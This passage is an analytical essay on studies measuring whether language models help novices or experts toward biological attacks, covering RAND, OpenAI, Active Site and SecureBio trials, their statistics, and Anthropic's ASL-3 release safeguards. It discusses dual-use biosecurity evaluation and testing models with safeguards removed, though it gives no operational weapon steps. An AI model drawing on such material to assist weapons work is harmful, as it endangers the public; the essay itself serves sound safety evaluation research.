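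Leaving out laboratory work can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model might help people solve problems in the laboratory without improving the plan they wrote beforehand, and neither study would have detected that. A model that doesn't help with planning could still be very dangerous if planning isn't what holds attackers back. This weakens the usual defence of studying plans, which is that an attacker needs one. OpenAI's participants found dangerous information online more easily than the company had expected, and OpenAI concluded that access to laboratories and practical expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. If so, both studies measured uplift at a stage where attackers didn't need much help.

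The historical record supports the view that biological attacks are difficult. Mouton and colleagues cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about 0.02%) were biological, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. They suggested that the difficulty of the task could explain why all the plans were poor. They also suggested that the participants might have been unable to imitate real attackers, or that the exercise itself might have kept them from developing a workable plan. Either of these two problems could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

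Walsh also objected to the way both studies reduced text to numbers. Two of RAND's plans could receive the same score for different reasons, and knowing the reasons could help officials decide where to put defences. In OpenAI's scoring, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, so someone who got nearly everything right could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a real attempt would also fail at the missing step, and it applied the rule only within each part of a task. The rule makes sense for judging whether someone would succeed, but it is less suitable for detecting early signs of uplift, which was the purpose of OpenAI's "early warning system".

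Walsh also objected that OpenAI had used a single scenario, which might not represent others. This was partly mistaken, since the five tasks covered different agents and processes, but OpenAI's participants, unlike RAND's teams, did not have to combine them into one plan.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the footnote undermined the study's conclusion.

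The Bonferroni correction guards against fishing for results. Someone who runs 20 unrelated tests at the 5% level should expect about one to come out significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each. Marcus argued that OpenAI had not been fishing. It had one obvious question in advance, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and the natural way to answer it was to add up the accuracy scores and run a single test. He thought that OpenAI had made a real effect look like noise by correcting for many tests. He assumed this was an honest mistake, but he would have sent the paper back for revision.

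Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more biologists got high scores with GPT-4 than without it. He reasoned that if the model made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, the same as five tails in five coin tosses. On one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, so he argued that the model might have made success four times as likely.

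OpenAI's publication contains a partial reply. OpenAI warned against relying on significance tests in safety research, because they are designed to avoid false alarms, and a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. It also noted that GPT-4 had a "moderately large", though not statistically significant, effect on the number of tasks on which biologists reached the threshold. Marcus was wrong to complain that OpenAI had not said which significance test it used, since an appendix names it.

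Marcus has the better argument on the main point, but the evidence for an effect is weaker than he suggested. A single test of total accuracy would have answered the question most directly, but OpenAI listed five measures and two groups of participants without saying which comparison was primary. Choosing total accuracy after seeing that it was significant is the kind of selection that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant to prevent. The footnote doesn't specify whether the significant difference was among the biologists, the students or both.

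The results on the five tasks also aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 biologists did all of them. If a few of the most skilled happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task, whether or not the model helped. The fourfold difference could also be due to chance. Only five biologists reached the threshold on that task, and if the model had no effect, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

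Marcus rightly proposed repeating the study with more experts and a single test registered in advance. Without such a repeat, the fairest reading was that GPT-4 without safeguards probably helped biologists somewhat to find and write down information, though the study could not measure precisely how much. Even this reading differs from RAND's finding that the teams with a model did slightly worse.

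### The announcements and the data

RAND's public summary was more confident than its results justified. In its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), published on the same day as the report, RAND wrote that existing language models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", and inferred that they did not increase the operational risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh replied that the exercise had tested only whether people could write a plan. The summary also did not mention the number of teams, the refusals, or that RAND had tested only two models.

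The full report was more careful than the newsletter. It stated that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that the exercise could not have detected a difference smaller than about one point on the nine-point scale. But the overstatement began in the report's own key findings, which placed attack planning beyond the models' "capability frontier". That is a claim about what the models could do, whereas the data show only that 12 teams did not benefit greatly.

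In RAND's defence, the newsletter did say that research should continue as the technology developed. Mouton made the same point to the press, and DailyAI quoted the warning that later models might close the knowledge gap even though existing ones could not. However, this caveat about the future did not address Walsh's criticism, which concerned what RAND had shown about the models of the time.

Walsh thought that OpenAI might also have overstated its finding by describing a test of access to information as a test of "biological threat creation". The words "at most" are also hard to justify, because the 0.88-point gain was an estimate from 50 people and the true effect could have been larger or smaller. Other outlets simplified the result further. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary, described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search", although every average change in accuracy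 and completeness that OpenAI reported was positive. According to Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, the technology site Gizmodo instead suggested that OpenAI wanted to ease concerns because policymakers were putting pressure on it.

RAND's January 2024 announcement was about "today's" models, which newer ones soon superseded. In 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by other RAND researchers, concluded from conversations with three models from 2024 that they could give accurate technical guidance. The two works don't contradict each other, despite the later one's title. The later work examined what newer models could explain and didn't compare people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

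## The laboratory trials of 2025

The 2024 studies tested what people could write, but OpenAI had concluded that laboratory access and practical skill were more likely to hold an attacker back. AI companies could put off testing that idea while their models did worse than biologists on benchmarks, because a model that can't answer practical questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. According to METR, benchmark results stopped providing this reassurance in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that other models also outscored most experts on the test.

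Benchmarks could no longer rule out the risk, but a high score didn't show what a novice could do with the model. Researchers had to watch people work in a laboratory to find out.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre best known for nuclear weapons, ran a trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that five of them, chosen at random, used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted the same three-day task of getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

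On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 26% of the time. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it mentions only one further success in the control group, which would make that group's total two. Laboratory experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people could do alone.

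The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues also decided that their task was too easy. They thought almost nobody in the control group should be able to finish a good test, because otherwise a model has little room to help.

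### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site's trial was 15 times larger and had the opposite problem, because almost nobody in either group finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people from the Boston area took part between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

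After four hours of training in using language models, participants were randomly assigned to an AI group of 77 people or a control group of 76. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than they were in RAND's exercise. The control group could search the internet and read discussion forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help.

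The five tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The primary endpoint was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

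Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design before it began. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The researchers later changed some rules. After the last session, for example, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied made the old one unrealistic. They did so before learning who was in which group, so they could not have used the change to favour either group.

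Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and found no significant one (*P* = 0.759). So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, according to Active Site's summary.

| Task | Part of the primary endpoint | AI group | Control group |
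|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | No | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | Yes | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | Yes | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | Yes | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | No | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was significant among all 153 participants, but the difference in growing cells came close (*P* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells against 63% of the other group, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal, but this probably did little harm because it removed 13 people from one group and 12 from the other. A bigger concern is that Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons,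 reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in 2024 would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step. If the models mainly helped people to get started, the AI group would be ahead at most of the steps that followed. Help with starting would still matter, since people who start and persist may eventually finish.

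To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, and allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range and an 85.5% chance of being above 1.

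The same analysis estimates that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, even though fewer people with AI than without it did so in the trial. Only nine people finished, so the estimate relies heavily on how everyone did at each task. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with each task, but the results for assembling DNA raise some doubt about that. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data. AI most likely helped modestly, but the trial did not establish this.

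### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these predictions with the results.

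| | Control group completing the core tasks | AI group completing the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, so the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. The virologists were more accurate about the relative gain from AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, close to the Bayesian estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Much of the virologists' error was about novices' ability rather than AI's effect. METR considers the trial valuable partly because it measured how often novices succeed unaided, which had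 been a major point of disagreement.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

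This small revision makes sense because the risk in 2028 depends on later models and on many factors other than laboratory skill. The estimates also moved closer together, but Parry and colleagues had shown the forecasters one another's answers as well as the results, so the trial may not fully explain the convergence. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They evidently thought the trial measured something relevant, and a large positive result would have changed their estimates more than the null result did.

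### What the trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but METR points out that models tend to beat new benchmarks within months, so a benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and letting participants use one more model adds little to the total.

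Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of sessions could begin. They published the results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. For most of the trial, participants used models available in June 2025. METR counts four frontier models as launching while the trial ran, and Hong and colleagues name two that participants received, GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

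The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which also authorised publication. AI companies stood to gain from a null result, but they had no authority over the design, and the registered plan and blinded assessment left little room to influence the result. METR's praise for the trial isn't independent, since a METR researcher was a senior author.

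### Better results on a screen

Eight days after Active Site's paper, researchers from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published a study that seemed to contradict it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions, usually on a single task.

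Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with models, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline claim is that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) and is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

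The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that 17% is still a low score, but the questions were hard for everyone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without AI scored 22%. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The novices did better with models on seven of the eight problem sets. The exception was a long virology design task, on which they scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, so a model had less to add, and they had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The commentary criticizes the study for getting its noisiest results on this kind of directly dual-use work, which is fair because the study was presented as evidence about misuse.

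According to the study's summary of its finding on safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. In the body of the paper, however, 89.6% is the share whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty. Some of these participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

### Why the results differ

The results of *LLM Novice Uplift* and the Active Site trial are compatible because the two studies measured different things. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both papers, interprets the results to mean that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. An on-screen task ends with the answer, but in the laboratory people have to turn that answer into many small actions, and one contaminated sample can undo a week's work. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful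 than any single language model, which suggests that participants needed to see how things are done.

But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that people often confuse basic laboratory technique, which a beginner can learn in weeks, with expert judgement, which takes years. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the control group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to be difficult without a teacher.

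Bad advice also held people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose which materials to combine and how, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong items, and then used the wrong ones.

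| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made a wrong choice on the computer, 17 had made the right choices but failed at the laboratory work, and 17 never requested materials. Among those who chose correctly, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work.

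Better models can stop giving wrong advice, even though they won't improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. The forecasters may therefore have been too cautious when they predicted, after seeing the results, that only 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. SecureBio researchers worked on the reanalysis, the essay on laboratory skill and the computer-based study, so the three are not independent of each other. The counts from the notebooks are still much stronger evidence than a general argument about skill.

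Many participants may also have used the models poorly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment could have helped a model diagnose it. In the computer-based study, the best model working alone scored 49% on one set of molecular biology questions, while the novices with models scored 25%. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when the models' answers differed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

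Hong and colleagues found no tendency for the heaviest AI users in Active Site's trial to do best at the cell-growing task. This is weak evidence against the idea that poor use of the models was the main problem, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and those who ask more don't necessarily ask well. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

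British government tests suggest that models can help more in the laboratory than Active Site found. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of testing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported two of its results. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The first result concerns written instructions, so it is closer to the computer-based study than to Active Site's endpoint. The second doesn't show how much AI helped, because some of Active Site's novices succeeded without it.

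The physical obstacles may also matter less to an attacker who can get someone else to do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. For that novice, the gains on computer-based tasks could matter more than the null result in the laboratory. Neither study tested AI-assisted design combined with outsourced laboratory work.

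### Whether to test novices or experts

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study, because specialists should benefit from a model before novices do. Some past attackers had training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. If companies strengthen their safeguards only when novices start to succeed, specialists may already have had dangerous help for some time.

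The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber specialists. That is a good reason to keep testing novices, but it doesn't resolve the point about timing. The computer-based study didn't measure uplift for experts either, because its experts worked without AI. OpenAI's 2024 study gave biologists a model, but only for written tasks.

One practical reason to start with novices is that they are similar enough for random assignment to produce two comparable groups of about 75 people. Experts vary more, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology may both count as experts. One proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results. The two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and whatever an expert learned from a model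 during the first could carry over to the second.

METR also thinks researchers should begin piloting trials with experts now. It expects these to be substantially harder to run, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and the research needs closer oversight. Success is also harder to define. Active Site could check its novices' samples against a known standard, but no such standard exists for an expert trying to make something new.

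## What a null result from a small trial can rule out

RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all looked for a benefit from AI, and none found a statistically significant one in its main analysis. These results don't show that AI gives no benefit, because chance differences between groups in a small trial can hide a real effect.

Medical statisticians have warned for decades against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference in cure rates that doctors would have considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a gap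 of up to 20 percentage points. The mistake is still common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a nonsignificant finding misread it as a sign of no effect.

### What a trial of a given size can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the trial would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. Both depend on the design, so researchers can work them out before recruiting anyone. A confidence interval is calculated from the results. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect.

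Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group, *n*, when a trial compares two success rates. With *p*₀ for the control group's rate and *p*₁ for the AI group's, it is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test (one that can detect a difference in either direction) at the usual 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*).

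Active Site had about 76 people per group, and 6.6% of its control group completed the core tasks. With those two numbers in the formula, *p*₁ comes to about 22.1%:

7.84 × (0.062 + 0.172) ÷ 0.155² ≈ 76

The smallest difference that a trial like this would have an 80% chance of detecting is therefore about 15.5 percentage points. AI would have to more than triple the success rate to produce a difference that large, and the trial would often miss smaller gains.

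| True success rate with AI | Gain over a control group at 6.6% | Chance of detection with 76 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 5 points | 19% | 515 |
| 13.2% | 6.6 points (a doubling) | 28% | 318 |
| 16.6% | 10 points | 50% | 157 |
| 22.1% | 15.5 points | 80% | 76 |

The trial used a one-sided test, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 13 points by the same formula. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12% of people) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%). Gan warns against calculating power after a trial, because researchers who use the effect they observed are restating the *p*-value. That objection matters little here, because Hong and colleagues took only the control group's success rate from the data and assumed the effect sizes.

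Hong and colleagues had planned for a much more sensitive trial. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. If 18.8% of the control group had succeeded, the trial would have had about a 75% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, even with a two-sided test. At the actual rate of 6.6%, the chance was 28%. The researchers suggest running larger pilot studies to estimate the success rate better, or giving participants more time to finish, but either would slow down a rapid policy study.

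Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what a trial can rule out than the smallest detectable effect. Hong and colleagues report that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a model that cuts success by three quarters and with one that multiplies it by 2.6, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%. A standard interval for the difference in percentage points runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The two upper limits disagree because only nine people finished, too few to estimate either group's rate precisely. On both measures, the results count against a gain of 15 points, partly because the AI group did slightly worse, but they don't count against a doubling of the success rate.

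The 2024 studies had less power than their published descriptions might suggest. Mouton and colleagues gave a limit of about one point for RAND's sample. That is the smallest observed difference that would have reached significance, and a true effect of that size would have missed significance about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have had to be about 1.4 points. The researchers also estimated that detecting the observed difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger, but under the squaring rule it would be closer to 20 times, or roughly 250 teams.

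OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. Gan calculates that a trial needs 26 people per group to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call large. OpenAI's study had 25 per group, and its correction for multiple comparisons made effects even harder to detect.

Researchers can gain statistical power without recruiting more people if they accept more false alarms. Gan notes that researchers sometimes relax the significance level when they worry more about missing an effect. In a trial of Active Site's size, accepting a 10% chance, instead of 2.5%, of finding a benefit when the model provides none would lower the smallest detectable difference from 15.5 points to about 11. OpenAI's argument that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm is a good reason to make this trade, provided that researchers do so before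 they see the data.

Combining small trials can also reveal effects that individual trials miss. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Combined, they showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. This is harder for AI because each uplift study has tested different models on different tasks, whereas the drugs stayed much the same across trials. A combined estimate would describe an average across models rather than the specific model being considered for release.

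### How far a null result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose an official gives a 30% probability to the claim that a model's uplift exceeds the dangerous level. A study has 80% power to detect uplift at that level and a 5% false-positive rate, so it misses a real danger 20% of the time and correctly gives a null result for a harmless model 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability of danger is:

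(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 8%

If the study has only 20% power, it misses a real danger 80% of the time:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 27%

A finding of "no significant difference" should make the official much less worried if it comes from the stronger study, but hardly less worried if it comes from the weak one. A positive result from the weak study would be more informative than its null result, and would raise the probability from 30% to 63%.

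People who start with very different views will still disagree after a good study. A null result from a study with 80% power would lower one person's confidence that the effect exists from 70% to 33%, and another's from 5% to 1%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, so their continued disagreement doesn't show that either is ignoring it.

The calculation also assumes that the study measures the right thing. Power accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for whether a written plan or a laboratory task is a good proxy for an attack. If there were a 25% chance that the proxy completely missed the way a dangerous model helps, a null result from the stronger study would lower the official's 30% to about 15% instead of 8%. Adding participants would not make the proxy any better.

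### Showing that an effect is small enough

No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough one can show that the effect is too small to matter. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first set the largest difference they would consider negligible in each direction. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is above the upper limit and that it is below the lower limit, using a one-sided test for each. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

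Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. When a trial has too few participants, an ordinary test gives a null result, which readers may find reassuring, but an equivalence test gives a wide interval that crosses the limit, so the researchers have to report that they don't know.

For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit of the confidence interval matters, because the concern is whether a chatbot makes attackers more successful. Drug regulators have a similar test for side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls it "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of harm by an unacceptable amount. The agency asks for a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. With either interval, the Active Site results would pass if the largest acceptable increase were 10 percentage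 points, but fail if it were five points or a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues did not set an acceptable increase in advance, so none of these comparisons counts as a formal test, and anyone setting one now could pick a value that gives the result they want.

Even a pass at 10 points may only reflect a task that was too hard. If almost nobody completes the task, the two groups will look alike however good the model is. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that can't detect real differences makes treatments look more similar than they are and raises the risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent. It prefers trials with a third group, so that researchers can check whether a drug already known to work beats a placebo. An uplift trial could do the same by giving a third group a human tutor. If tutored novices did no better than those with only the internet, the trial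 would be a poor test of whether a chatbot helps.

Choosing the limit is harder for attacks than for most side effects. Hickey and colleagues say that the smallest difference that matters has to come from clinical judgement, not from a statistician. Doctors can draw on experience with many patients, but officials have almost no experience of mass-casualty biological attacks. OpenAI found no agreed threshold for dangerous uplift and expected any threshold to change as laboratory services become easier to obtain.

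Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Say that 100 people a year attempt an attack, and that anyone who masters the laboratory work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going on to kill a million people. Each percentage point that a model adds to laboratory success then adds 100 expected deaths a year:

100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

If officials will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year, the limit is 0.1 points. If the chance of going on to kill a million people is 1 in a million instead, the limit is 10 points. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth, because such attacks are too rare to provide the data.

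Whether a trial is feasible depends largely on how small a gain it must rule out. If 6.6% of the control group succeed and the model truly adds nothing, a trial with 80% power and a 5% error rate needs about 76 people per group to show that the gain is below 10 percentage points. To show that it is below 0.1 points, the trial would need about 760,000 per group. A laboratory trial can therefore rule out a large increase in novices' success, but if even a tiny increase would be unacceptable, officials will have to rely on other evidence or on safeguards that don't depend on such evidence.

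### When a study is worth the delay

A study helps a decision-maker only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a company has to choose between releasing a finished model as it is and adding strict safeguards that would also hinder legitimate biologists. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the model's uplift exceeds the dangerous level. Releasing a dangerous model as it is would do 100 units of harm, and putting safeguards on a harmless one would do 20. For simplicity, the safeguards always work.

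| Policy | Loss if the model is dangerous (30%) | Loss if it is harmless (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Add safeguards | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Run a study with 80% power; add safeguards only if it finds uplift | 20 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Run a study with 20% power; add safeguards only if it finds uplift | 80 | 1 | 24.7 |

Without a study, the company should add the safeguards and expect to lose 14 units. The stronger study reduces the expected loss to 6.7 units, so it is worth up to 7.3 units before subtracting any losses from running it. If nobody can use the model while the study runs, and each month of waiting adds one unit of loss, the study is worth doing if it takes less than about seven months. Active Site published its results nearly eight months after its trial's first session.

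The weaker study isn't worth even a day's delay, because the company should add safeguards whatever the study finds. Releasing the model without them is the better choice only if the probability of danger is below about 17%, and a null result from a study with 20% power leaves it at 27%. If the company leaves the safeguards off because of a null result, it does worse than if it had never run the study.

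Hickey and colleagues report that some methodologists accept underpowered trials, partly because they think some knowledge is better than none. This view is reasonable when later researchers can combine the results, or when the people deciding know how little a null result means, but it is a poor argument for delaying a release.

A strong study can also be useless to a decision-maker if the possible harm is great enough. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. The company should then leave the safeguards off only if the probability of danger is below about 2%, but a null result from a study with 80% power lowers that probability only to 8%. The study would need about 96% power for a null result to change the decision.

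## Tests that AI developers run before a release

AI companies must decide whether to add safeguards to each finished model or release it as it is, and several have written rules for making this decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, lists levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one requires. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) defines one of these levels as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

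In 2025, Anthropic tested its new models against this level before release. If a model reached the level, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was well below it, the company had to replace its basic protections with a stricter set called ASL-3. Anthropic says these include separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights.

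A company that starts building such filters only after a trial has found a danger may have to delay its release. METR believes that recent filters took teams of engineers months to develop. When Anthropic had to decide whether to build the safeguards, it did not yet know whether its next model would need them.

### The trial of Claude Opus 4

The model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card, the document of test results that a company publishes with a model, Anthropic describes an uplift trial with groups of eight to ten people hired through two outside firms. They had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the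 plans. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether Deloitte knew who had used a model.

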